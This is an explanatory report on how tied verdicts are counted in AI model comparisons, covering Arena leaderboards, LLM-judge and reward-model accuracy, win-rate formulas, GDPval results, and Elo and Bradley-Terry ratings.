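# Counting ties in win rates, arena ratings and reward-model accuracy

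## What counts as a tie, and where ties come from

Pairwise comparison is a common way to rank AI models on open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. A judge, either a person or another AI model, reads two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Leaderboards combine thousands of these verdicts. Developers also use such verdicts to train and test reward models, which stand in for human judges. Often the judge prefers neither answer, and whoever adds up the verdicts must decide how to count the tie.

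A visitor to Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, asks for a short email declining a wedding invitation. Two unnamed models each write a decent one, and the visitor has no preference, so they press "tie". If the first model had won, the record would show 1 for it and 0 for the other. An analyst could score the tie as a half for each model, as in chess, or as 0 for both, since neither won. The analyst could also discard the comparison or count ties separately. Published AI evaluations use all four methods.

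Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes its design and calls each comparison a battle. Voters compare models rather than give marks because a large crowd of strangers will not share one grading scale. The routine has changed little since. The site reveals the two models' names only after the vote and draws new models for the next prompt (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). Votes cast after the names are revealed do not count towards the rankings (Arena, *FAQ*). Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes in January 2024. By 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second at 1,520 (Arena, 2026). The points come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that estimates each competitor's strength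 from a record of wins and losses. Other groups have copied the format, and "arena" is now a general word for a leaderboard built from battles.

The win rate, the share of its comparisons that a model wins, is a simpler summary than a rating. In a table of win rates printed by Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo had 68% against an older version of GPT-4 over 2,564 battles, and the older version had 32% against GPT-4 Turbo. The two figures add up to 100%, although the ballot had a tie button. They would do so if ties were left out or if each tie was split between the two models, and the percentages alone don't show which was done.

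Many comparisons are made by models instead of people. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a reward model as typically a language model that outputs a single score for a response instead of text. Developers use these scores to choose among candidate answers and as the target in further training. An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted to grade or compare answers. To test either one, researchers collect answers whose order of quality they already know and measure accuracy, the share of cases in which the model ranks the better answer first. The cases are often pairs, but most cases in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used test of reward models, require picking the one correct answer out of four. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that people who train models on human feedback commonly call this accuracy a "win rate" as well, but it measures how well a judge ranks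 answers, not how often a competitor wins.

### Where ties come from

The most obvious source of ties is a voter who presses a tie button, but that vote can mean different things. On their site, Chiang and colleagues gave unsure voters two buttons, "tie" and "both are bad". Voters with no preference after the first answer could also keep chatting until they had one. LMArena, as the site was later called, told voters that they might find two responses to be a tie, but also that they need not vote when unsure. The same hesitation can therefore be recorded as a tie or not recorded at all. A "both are bad" vote also records a judgement that neither answer is acceptable, which an ordinary tie does not.

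People at least recognise a tie when the two items are identical. Li, He and colleagues (2026) built *IsoVRBench*, a benchmark for reward models that score generated video. In a rating task, they included 64 control pairs that showed the same clip on both sides, and the raters judged all 64 pairs to be ties.

An AI judge can also declare a tie if its prompt allows one. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) gave its judges five options, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and had them compare an answer with itself 4,000 times. A DeepSeek judge returned a tie in 95.8% of these trials and preferred one of the two identical texts in the other 4.2%, or about one trial in 24. This does not prove that people are more reliable, because a judge with that error rate would make no mistakes on 64 control pairs about one time in sixteen.

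Ties also arise when two answers are scored separately and receive the same score. Most reward models and many LLM judges score answers this way. How often ties occur depends heavily on how fine the scale is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 different values. Among pairs of similar answers to the same prompt, 66.5% had equal GPT-5 scores, while only 16.1% had equal reference scores, which he took as the truth.

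Landesberg then showed the same model, GPT-5, both answers in each of 7,000 pairs and asked for A, B or TIE. It returned a tie on 3.9% of them, whereas its separate scores tied on 59.8% of the same pairs. On 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference had a preference. When asked to compare the answers directly, GPT-5 picked a side on 97.9% of these and agreed with the reference on 78.5%. Some of the 7,000 pairs were easy (500 of them set a normal answer against an unhelpful one), but it seems safe to conclude that most of this judge's tied scores came from a coarse scale rather than an inability to tell the answers apart.

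With reward models too, the tie rate, or share of all comparisons that end in a tie, depends on the judge as well as the answers. Li and colleagues built 8,000 pairs of videos by taking a clip and making one aspect of it worse, for example by shuffling its segments, so one video in each pair is better by construction. On the same pairs, LiFT tied 61% of the time, VideoScore2 27% and VisionReward 21%, while PickScore and VideoReward rarely tied.

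Such ties are also fairly easy to remove. *IRPM* (2026) describes a reward model that writes out its scores, and defines a tie strictly as two equal scores. The average tie rate was 8.2%. When the researchers sampled eight scores for each answer and compared the averages, the rate fell to 0.47%, and they took the remaining ties to be mostly ambiguous cases. The drop need not mean that the model got better at telling answers apart, because an average of eight scores can take many more values than a single score, so even two equally good answers will seldom have exactly the same average.

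The kind of task matters for the same reason. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that ties are far rarer in text generation than in classification, because automatic metrics rarely give two generated texts the same score. Two systems can easily get the same score on a classification item because both are right.

Rounding can create ties that were not in the data. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI agents on research tasks, rounds every score to three decimals before deciding who won. That left 4 of 168 agent pairs tied on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on another. Tasks that are too easy also produce many ties. On one task left out of the count, five entries scored a perfect 1.000, which would have added ten more tied pairs.

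An evaluator can instead set a tie threshold, a score difference below which two answers count as tied. Rounding has a similar effect but is less consistent. When scores are rounded to three decimal places, 0.0136 and 0.0144 tie at 0.014, but 0.0144 and 0.0146 round to different values, so one of them wins even though they are closer together.

Finally, some ties come from contradictory verdicts. LLM judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the two verdicts disagree. This can produce many ties. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the answers reversed 32% of a small model's verdicts and 12 to 15% of stronger models' verdicts.

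### Tied votes, tied labels and tied ranks

The email example was a tied vote, one judgement about two answers. In a benchmark, either the label or the prediction can be a tie. A label tie is a pair that the human or reference judgement calls equal. A prediction tie is a pair for which the reward model or judge under test outputs equal scores or no preference. A pair can be one without being the other. Landesberg's 16.1% were label ties and his 66.5% were prediction ties, and the gap between them matters to anyone who relies on the judge. The video pairs of Li and colleagues have no label ties, so every prediction tie there is a failure to detect a real difference.

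*Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of ways to reduce bias in LLM judges, includes both predicted ties and tie labels. It counts a predicted tie as correct if the label is also a tie and incorrect if the label is "A". For one dataset, the researchers wrote pairs whose expected verdict is always a tie, some with two identical answers, so that any preference must come from bias. The "Ties" subset of *RewardBench 2* doesn't fit either definition neatly. It contains prompts with several valid answers, and a reward model has to score every valid answer above every wrong one.

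Leaderboards also have ties between ranks. Arena publishes a raw rank and a rank spread for each model. The raw rank is the model's position when the site sorts the models by score, and no two models share one. The rank spread is the range of positions the model could hold, given the confidence intervals, which show how far each score might be off. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

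For example, a Meta model that ranked third on Arena in November 2026 had a score of 1511, plus or minus 6, which put its interval at 1505 to 1517. The intervals of the two Google models ahead of it started at 1516 and 1517. Neither was wholly above 1517, so the Meta model's best possible rank was 1. Five models below it had intervals that reached 1505 or higher. Those five and the two Google models could all be better than it, which made its worst possible rank 8. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, so the Meta model was tied with the leader.

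Two models could be tied in rank without anyone pressing "tie", for example if they split 1,000 battles 500 to 500. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) announced a new way of weighting battles that widened the confidence intervals, and warned that the rankings would show more ties as a result, although no votes had changed. More data will usually separate the ranks of two models that differ in strength, because the intervals shrink, but it doesn't change the share of voters who cannot choose between two responses. This report covers tied votes, label ties and prediction ties, not tied ranks, which are a matter of statistical uncertainty.

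### What a tie can be worth

Ties can be scored as in chess, with half a win for each model. When a judge is being evaluated, the judge gets half a mark for a tie, which *IRPM* justifies as the accuracy that a coin toss would earn on average. Arena's early rating code, as quoted by a user in the online discussion *Human level representation?*, entered 0.5 for both an ordinary tie and a both-bad vote, so it recorded two different judgements as the same result. Half credit in a rating also treats a tie as a sign that the two models are about equally strong, an assumption that *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) disputes.

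The harshest treatment counts a tie as a failure. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) has a judge give whole-number scores from 1 to 10 to the four answers in each *RewardBench 2* item, and marks the judge correct only if the right answer alone gets the top score. The paper's stated reason is to avoid rewarding judges that cannot tell answers apart. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* applies the rule to competitors, so a tie is a win for neither. Counting ties as failures can lower scores drastically. When Li and colleagues counted them as wrong in their main results, LiFT scored 19.5% on pairs where guessing would score 50%.

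Exclusion removes ties from both the count of successes and the count of comparisons. Arena publishes a version of its text leaderboard without ties, in which the top model keeps 3,309 of its 4,273 votes, or about 77%. For a judge, exclusion measures how good its decisions are when it makes one, but not how often it makes one. Landesberg's GPT-5 scores agreed with the reference on 67.6% of pairs when ties were excluded and 55.2% when ties received half credit.

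The remaining option is to keep the tie as a third outcome, alongside a win and a loss. *Judging the Judges* does this by treating "tie" as a label that a judge can get right or wrong. A rating system does it by giving ties their own probability. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) argues for this on the grounds that ties make up a notable portion of human comparisons and that Elo, the chess rating system that the early Arena used, does not account for them. *Before the Action* (2026), which ranks models by the hypotheses they generate, combines treatments by first converting an "about equal" verdict into half a win for each side and then fitting a rating model with a separate parameter for ties.

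## Four ways to compute a win rate when some comparisons are tied

Suppose a system wins a share w of its comparisons, ties a share t and loses a share l, so that w + t + l = 1. Its "win rate" could then be any of four numbers:

- the wins-only rate, w, which treats a tie like a loss
- the half-win rate, w + t/2
- the tie-excluded rate, w/(w + l)
- the win-or-tie rate, w + t, which treats a tie like a win

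For a system with 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses in 100 comparisons, these come to 40%, 60%, 67% and 80%.

The formulas differ only in how many ties they count as wins. The wins-only rate counts none, the half-win rate counts half, and the win-or-tie rate counts all. The tie-excluded rate is equivalent to dividing the ties in the same proportion as the decided comparisons. The system above won two thirds of its decided comparisons, so adding two thirds of its 40 ties (26.7) to its 40 wins gives its tie-excluded rate of 66.7%. An analyst who excludes ties is in effect assuming that a judge forced to choose would have split them in the same proportion as the other comparisons, while one who counts them as half-wins is assuming an even split.

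Another summary is the net rate, w − l. Since t = 1 − w − l, the half-win rate equals w + (1 − w − l)/2, which simplifies to ½ + (w − l)/2. The net rate is therefore the half-win rate rescaled to run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, and the two always rank systems in the same order.

### How the choice can change the order

The half-win and tie-excluded rates are also closely related. Their distances from one half are:

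half-win rate − ½ = (w − l)/2

tie-excluded rate − ½ = w/(w + l) − ½ = (w − l)/(2(w + l))

Since w + l = 1 − t, it follows that:

half-win rate − ½ = (1 − t) × (tie-excluded rate − ½)

The factor 1 − t is positive unless every comparison is a tie, so the two rates are always on the same side of 50% and give the same winner in any single head-to-head. The margins differ because ties pull the half-win rate towards 50%. With 40% ties, a tie-excluded rate 16.7 points above 50% becomes a half-win rate 10 points above 50%.

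The order can change when several systems play a common baseline, because each system then has its own tie rate and its own value of 1 − t. If two systems have the same tie rate, all four formulas rank them the same way. These two pairs of systems have different tie rates:

| System | Wins / ties / losses | Wins only | Half-win | Ties excluded | Win or tie | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 / 40 / 20 | 40% | 60% | 66.7% | 80% | +20 |
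| Y | 50 / 10 / 40 | 50% | 55% | 55.6% | 60% | +10 |
| P | 10 / 88 / 2 | 10% | 54% | 83.3% | 98% | +8 |
| Q | 65 / 0 / 35 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | +30 |

X scores higher than Y on every measure except the wins-only rate, which counts ties and losses the same. Y has more wins than X but also loses twice as often.

P and Q are a harder case. P leads by 83% to 65% when ties are excluded, but Q leads by 65% to 54% when ties count as half-wins. P might be a light update of the baseline that gives nearly the same answer most of the time, and Q a quite different model. Both figures for P are correct, because it usually wins when there is a difference but differs in only 12 comparisons out of 100.

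The choice between P and Q depends on how much weight a loss gets relative to a win. Suppose a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts k points. Per 100 comparisons, P then scores 10 − 2k and Q scores 65 − 35k, and the two are equal when k is 5/3. Half-win counting sets k at 1, so Q comes out ahead. A company replacing a model that its customers already rely on may mind a worse answer twice as much as it values a better one, which sets k at 2 and makes P the better choice.

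Half-win counting can reverse the order of two systems even when their tie rates are much closer than 88% and 0%. For example, tie-excluded win rates of 56% and 55% are 6 and 5 points above an even score. The order reverses if the stronger system's share of decided comparisons is less than five sixths of the weaker system's. If the weaker system ties 20% of the time, the stronger one falls behind once its tie rate is just over 33%. Systems near the top of a leaderboard are often about a point apart, so the tie convention can decide their order.

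### What the rates estimate, and how precisely

The half-win rate estimates the chance that the system wins on a random prompt if a coin toss settles every tie. Statisticians call this the probability of superiority, with ties split. The tie-excluded rate estimates the chance that the system wins when the judge has a preference. The wins-only rate estimates the chance that the judge prefers the system's answer, and the win-or-tie rate estimates the chance that the judge does not prefer the opponent's.

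When two opponents tie some of their comparisons, their wins-only rates add up to less than 100% and their win-or-tie rates add up to more than 100%. Both can therefore have a win-or-tie rate above 50%.

The sampling error depends on the formula as well. If the n comparisons are independent, the standard errors (the typical distances between estimate and truth) are:

- wins-only rate: √(w(1 − w)/n)
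- win-or-tie rate: √(l(1 − l)/n)
- tie-excluded rate, r: √(r(1 − r)/(n(1 − t))), because only n(1 − t) comparisons remain
- half-win rate: √((w + l − (w − l)²)/(4n))

Over 1,000 comparisons, P's tie-excluded rate of 83.3% has a standard error of 3.4 points, and its half-win rate of 54% has a standard error of 0.5 points. Both rates still lead to the same test of whether P is better than the baseline, because the half-win rate is also closer to 50% (4 points away, compared with 33.3 for the tie-excluded rate).

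That test is the sign test, a standard method for paired comparisons. It drops the ties and calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur if wins and losses were equally likely. In large samples, the statistic is wins minus losses, divided by the square root of wins plus losses. P has 100 wins and 20 losses in 1,000 comparisons, so the statistic is 80/√120, or about 7.3. An analyst who starts from the half-win rate and makes the same assumption gets exactly the same value.

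A common mistake is to apply the ordinary standard-error formula for a percentage to the half-win rate, as if each tie were a coin flip between a win and a loss. For P over 100 comparisons, that formula gives a standard error of 5.0 points instead of the correct 1.7, so P's 54% looks no different from an even score. In a sign test, however, a split at least as uneven as P's 10 wins and 2 losses would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

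The sign test can safely drop ties because a tie favours neither side. But it tests only whether there is a difference, and P shows that a real difference can affect few comparisons. A higher tie-excluded rate also does not always mean stronger evidence of a difference. Q has a lower tie-excluded rate than P, but the evidence for its lead over the baseline is stronger, because a split at least as uneven as its 65 to 35 would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time over 100 comparisons.

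Medical statisticians face the same choice in some clinical trials. They compare each treated patient with each untreated patient, first on the most serious outcome, such as death, and then on milder ones, such as a hospital stay. If no outcome separates the two, the pair is tied. The win ratio, w/l, divides the treatment's wins by its losses and ignores ties. The win odds, (w + t/2)/(l + t/2), count each tie as half a win for each side. These are the tie-excluded and half-win rates written as odds.

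A treatment with P's record would have a win ratio of 5 and win odds of 1.17. With Q's record, both would be 1.86. A patient told only that a drug has a win ratio of 5 could easily overestimate their chance of benefiting from it, since 88 pairs in 100 showed no difference. Trial reports also give w − l, called the net benefit, which is 8 percentage points for P. The standard errors above do not apply to these trials, because each patient appears in many pairs and the pairs are not independent.

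### The case for each rate

The wins-only and win-or-tie rates depend heavily on how readily the judge declares a tie. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge, for example, tied 59.8% of pairs with separate scores and 3.9% with direct comparison. If two equally good systems had those tie rates, each would have a win-or-tie rate of about 80% and a wins-only rate of about 20% with separate scores, but about 52% and 48% with direct comparison. The half-win and tie-excluded rates would be 50% in both cases. Comparing win-or-tie rates from two evaluations with different judges is therefore risky, even if the prompts and the baseline are the same.

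Each rate can still suit a particular decision. The wins-only rate makes sense when only a visible improvement would justify switching systems. The win-or-tie rate makes sense for deciding whether a cheaper system could replace the current one without anyone noticing a decline. In both cases, the decision determines how a tie should count, so there is no need to split it evenly.

The strongest argument for excluding ties is that some of them occur because the voter failed to notice a difference. Suppose a hurried voter presses "tie" on three comparisons in ten, regardless of which answer is better. These ties remove wins and losses in equal proportion, so the tie-excluded rate stays the same on average, while the half-win rate moves towards 50% and understates the stronger system's lead.

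Ties probably do not fall at random, because a judge is more likely to declare one when the answers are close. Suppose two systems are evenly matched on 60% of prompts and one wins 80% of the rest. A judge who had to pick a winner every time would prefer the stronger system on 62% of prompts. If the judge instead declared a tie on every close prompt, the win rate would be 80% with ties excluded and 62% with each tie counted as half a win. Half-win counting gives the right answer here because the tied prompts would have split evenly.

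Counting a tie as half a win also suits ties that come from contradictory verdicts. In *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge compare the work of AI agents on 30 tasks, such as making slides and short videos, and recorded a tie when its two verdicts on a pair contradicted each other. Each side gets one vote in such a tie, so half a win is the average of the two votes. Excluding the tie would discard both verdicts, most likely on a pair that was hard to tell apart.

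Excluding ties does the most harm when the tie rate is not reported. MPI-SWS, a German research institute, runs a leaderboard that shows each model's win rate against each opponent with ties excluded. A second table counts the battles behind each win rate but also excludes ties. A reader of those two tables could not tell a model like P, which usually ties with its opponent, from one that wins 83% of all its battles.

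### AlpacaEval and GDPval

AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark from a Stanford research group, counts a draw as half a win in its code. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* describes the original design, in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of one reference model, OpenAI's Davinci003. Version 2.0 replaces the judge's verdict with its probability of preferring each answer, so an answer with a probability of 0.55 counts as 0.55 of a win. Exact ties become rare, and a near-tie still counts as about half a win.

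Counting each tie as half a win has a practical advantage when the reference model is fixed. If the judge compared the reference model's answers with themselves and tied every pair, the model would score 50%, the natural value for a system exactly as good as the reference. Its wins-only rate would be 0%, its win-or-tie rate would be 100%, and its tie-excluded rate would be undefined because no comparisons would remain. AlpacaEval matters less than it did. Its official leaderboard has not changed since December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide.

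OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, uses the win-or-tie rate as its headline result. Its tasks include writing a legal brief and planning a nurse's care for a patient. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that professionals from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. They label the model's work "better", "as good as" or "worse than" the expert's. "Better" counts as a win and "as good as" counts as a tie.

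*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 220 of the tasks. The best was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. It lost the other 52.4%, so it would be behind the experts however the ties were counted. Each model made three attempts at each task, and three graders judged each attempt, which gave nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in all. The standard error of the 47.6% would be 1.1 points if these comparisons were independent, and 3.4 points if all nine on each task had the same result. Comparisons on the same task probably resemble one another, so the actual standard error must be somewhere between the two.

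OpenAI rarely publishes wins and ties separately, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) does so for three models. It gives their "wins or ties", their "clear wins" and a third figure labelled "no ties". The share of ties is the difference between the first two figures, and the other rates follow from it:

| Model | Wins / ties / losses | Wins only | Half-win | Ties excluded | Win or tie (headline) | OpenAI's "no ties" |
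|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5 / 3.3 / 61.2 | 35.5% | 37.2% | 36.7% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8 / 21.1 / 29.1 | 49.8% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 70.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0 / 14.1 / 25.9 | 60.0% | 67.1% | 69.8% | 74.1% | 67.6% |

OpenAI presented GPT-5.2 Thinking as its first model to perform at or above the level of a human expert, because it beat or tied professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. It won 49.8%, tied 21.1% and lost 29.1%, so the professionals beat or tied the model in 50.2%. The model did better than the professionals, but a reader who takes 50% as the mark of equality will overestimate its lead. With the same share of ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would beat or tie them in 60.6% of comparisons.

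The choice of rate has a larger effect on the apparent progress between models. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the headline rate rose by 32 points, the half-win rate by 23 and the wins-only rate by 14. Ties account for more than half of the headline gain, because their share grew from 3.3% to 21.1%. That share probably grew because the newer model's work was more often as good as the expert's, which would be real progress. But it would also have grown if graders had become more willing to declare ties, and OpenAI did not publish figures that could separate the two explanations. By contrast, GPT-5.2 Pro leads GPT-5.2 Thinking by only 3 points on the headline rate but by 10 on the wins-only rate.

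OpenAI does not define "no ties", and the figures it publishes under that label don't match the tie-excluded rate. For both GPT-5.2 models, the published figure is more than 2 points below the tie-excluded rate and within 0.7 points of the half-win rate. This could be because graders also had to pick a winner for the pairs they had called ties. If so, they picked GPT-5.2 Thinking in about 53% of its ties and GPT-5.2 Pro in about 54%, although these models had won 63% and 70% of their decided comparisons. Such a nearly even split would be direct evidence for counting ties as half-wins rather than excluding them, but this interpretation of the label is a guess.

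The GDPval study treats ties in more than one way. Patwardhan and colleagues score a tie as 0.5 when measuring how well graders agree. Their cost analysis defines the win rate as how often graders rate the model's work better than the human's, which would exclude ties. But it gives GPT-5 a win rate of 39.0%, close to the 38.8% that OpenAI later reported for wins and ties together and well above the 35.5% for clear wins, so it seems to have used the headline figure, which includes ties.

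For that purpose, the win-or-tie rate is arguably the right one. In the analysis, a professional asks the model for a draft, spends 109 minutes reviewing it and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task alone in 404 minutes. A draft as good as an expert's own work would presumably pass, so a tie should save as much time as a win. Some losses might pass too. When other experts reviewed a set of GPT-5's losing entries, their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's.

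The choice made little difference to the published result, because GPT-5 had few ties. With a win rate of 39.0%, the professional works 1.12 times as fast as without the model, and with 35.5%, the professional would work 1.08 times as fast. The choice would make a large difference for a model with GPT-5.2 Thinking's record of wins and ties. If the times stayed the same, the professional would work 1.75 times as fast if ties were counted as successes and 1.28 times as fast if they weren't.

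*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, applies the same rule to dollar values. A win or a tie on a GDPval task earns the task's full dollar value, and a loss earns nothing. The paper justifies this as caution about partial credit. That holds for losses, since usable but weaker work earns nothing, but ties earn twice what they would under half-win counting. Full value for ties is still easy to defend here, because work that matches an expert's should be worth as much. The judge is a less certain part of the estimate. For one of the systems, this Gemini model agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons.

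Newer GDPval scores are higher, but they come without a split. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), from April, gives these win-or-tie rates:

| Model | Win or tie |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The results published with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* in September do not include GDPval.

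GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, so it beat the experts more often than it lost to them unless about 70% or more of the comparisons were ties. The size of its lead is much less certain. If it tied as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking did, its half-win rate would be about 74%, its tie-excluded rate 81% and its wins-only rate 64%.

The order of the models is uncertain too. GPT-5.5 scores 2.6 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, even though OpenAI recommends the Pro version for harder work. Half-win counting would reverse them if GPT-5.5's tie rate were more than 5.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro's. That is quite possible, since GPT-5.2 Thinking's tie rate was 7 points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro's. Half-win counting is less likely to reverse Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which scores 13 points higher. Claude's tie rate would have to be more than 26 points above Gemini's.

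A chart description in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning and computer use* hints at how GPT-5.4's score, which was also higher than its Pro version's, splits into wins and ties. It credits GPT-5.4 with 70.8% wins and 69.2% ties, which is impossible because they add up to 140%. The two numbers may instead be the win shares of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro. In that case, their tie rates would be 12.2% and 12.8%, and the standard model would also lead when ties count as half-wins, by 76.9% to 75.6%.

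## Half a win in Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

A model's win rate depends on its opponents. A model that wins 60% of its battles against strong models may be better than one that wins 70% against weak ones, and on a site with hundreds of models, most pairs rarely meet. Rating systems address this by giving each model a single number, its rating, and predicting each battle from the difference between the two models' ratings. AI leaderboards mostly use two such systems, Elo and Bradley-Terry. Neither gives a tie its own probability, so a tie is usually counted as half a win for each model.

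### One tie under Elo

Arpad Elo devised his system for chess in the 1960s. It starts from an expected score, the share of a battle's single point that a model should get, given the two ratings. For model A with rating R_A against model B with rating R_B, the expected score is:

E_A = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91. After the battle, A's rating changes in proportion to the difference between its actual and expected scores:

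new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

The actual score, S_A, is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. K sets how far one battle can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose A has 1300 points, B has 1200, and K is 4, the value in the Arena code that *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reprints. A's expected score is 0.64, so A would gain 1.44 points from a win and lose 2.56 from a loss. A tie changes A's rating by the average of those two amounts, 4 × (0.5 − 0.64) = −0.56, and B gains the 0.56 points that A loses.

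A tie brings two models' Elo ratings closer together unless they are already equal. A user in the discussion *Human level representation?* first wrote that Arena's two tie buttons had no effect on the Elo ranking, then noticed that they narrow the gap between the two models' scores.

The effect of a tie therefore depends on when it happens. Every model started at 1000 in Arena's code, so a tie between two new models left both ratings unchanged. The same tie would have moved each rating by 0.56 points if it had come later, when the ratings were 100 points apart.

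### The same rule in the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model estimates all the ratings at once from the whole record, so the order of the battles doesn't matter. It uses the same curve as Elo. The probability that model i beats model j is:

P_ij = 1/(1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

Many papers write this as p_i/(p_i + p_j), where p_i is a positive strength equal to 10^(R_i/400). If W_ij is the number of times i beat j, the best ratings are those that make the observed record most probable. Finding them means maximising the log-likelihood, a sum over all pairs of models:

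log L = Σ [W_ij log P_ij + W_ji log P_ji]

Only differences between ratings affect this sum, so adding the same number to every rating doesn't change it. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, describes Arena's usual conversion, which multiplies the fitted values by 400 and adds 1000. This makes them look like chess ratings without changing the predictions.

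P_ij and P_ji add up to 1, so a tie has probability zero. The standard solution is to count the ties between i and j, T_ij, and replace every W_ij with W_ij + T_ij/2. Each tie then adds ½ log P_ij + ½ log P_ji to the sum. This is the same as entering the battle twice, once as a win and once as a loss, each with half the usual weight. The added term is largest when P_ij is ½, so every tie counts as evidence that the two models are equal.

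An Elo update is a small step towards the Bradley-Terry solution, based on one battle. If R_i rises slightly, the battle's contribution to the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood changes in proportion to S_i − E_i, the same difference that Elo uses to update ratings. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that Elo ratings never converge, which helps if strengths are changing, while Bradley-Terry ratings fitted to all the data converge on the true strengths if those are fixed.

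When W includes half of each tie, the fitted P_ij estimates the half-win rate rather than the chance of an outright win. A model with a fitted value of 65% might win 65 battles in 100 and tie none, or win 50 and tie 30. Finding the chance of an outright win also requires the tie rate, or a statistical model such as Rao-Kupper or Davidson, which gives ties their own probability.

### How ties compress the scale

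Suppose one model has 50 wins, 30 ties and 20 losses against another. With only two models, the Bradley-Terry fit matches their record exactly, and the gap between their ratings is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of one side's score divided by the other's:

- with half-win counting: 400 × log₁₀(65/35) = 108 points
- with ties dropped: 400 × log₁₀(50/20) = 159 points

For fairly even pairs, ties multiply the rating gap by about 1 − t, the same factor as for the win-rate margin. Here that gives 0.7 × 159, or 111 points, close to the true 108. The compression is stronger for uneven pairs. A model that ties 30% of its battles can't have a half-win rate above 85%, so it can't lead by more than 301 points even if it never loses. If ties are dropped, there is no upper limit on the lead of a model that never loses.

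As with win rates, the smaller gap is about as strong evidence of a difference as the larger one. If the 100 battles are independent, the 108-point gap has a standard error of about 30 points and the 159-point gap has a standard error of about 46, so both gaps are about three and a half standard errors from zero.

Compression doesn't change the order of the models if every pair plays the same number of battles and ties at the same rate. But it makes rating gaps hard to compare between leaderboards. A 50-point lead with ties counted as half a win would be 56 points with ties dropped if the two models tie 10% of their battles, and 72 points if they tie 30%.

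Compression may explain part of a mismatch in Arena's early figures. In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues rated GPT-4 Turbo at 1217 points and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1153. That 64-point gap implies an expected score of 59% for GPT-4 Turbo, but their win-rate table lists 68% for the same pair.

The table probably leaves ties out, because the site's published code removes them before drawing such charts. But ties are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since they would have to make up about half of the battles between the two models. The two figures also come from different sets of votes, and the ratings depend on battles against many other models.

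### When the order changes

The order can change when tie rates differ between pairs. Suppose three models, A, B and C, play 100 battles per pair:

- A against C: 60 wins for A, no ties, 40 wins for C
- B against C: 10 wins for B, 88 ties, 2 wins for C
- A against B: 100 ties

Giving one match point for a win and half for a tie produces these totals, with ratings measured from C:

| Model | Match points | Rating with half-wins | Decided battles (won–lost) | Rating with ties dropped |
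|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | +56 | 60–40 | +70 |
| B | 104 | +42 | 10–2 | +280 |
| C | 86 | 0 | 42–70 | 0 |

A is ahead of B by 14 rating points with half-wins, but B is ahead of A by 209 with ties dropped.

At the best-fitting Bradley-Terry ratings, the number of match points the model predicts for each competitor equals the number it earned. When every pair plays equally often, a higher-rated competitor has a higher predicted total than a lower-rated one, because the model predicts that it will score more against each shared opponent and take more than half the points when the two play each other. The ratings are therefore in the same order as the totals. A has 110 match points and B has 104, so A comes first.

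Dropping ties leaves the battles unbalanced. A still has 100 battles, but B has only 12, and none of them are between A and B. Their win totals, 60 for A and 10 for B, are now a poor guide to their relative strength, since B had far fewer chances to win. The fit can compare them only through their results against C. A won 60% of its decided battles with C and B won 83%, so B ranks first.

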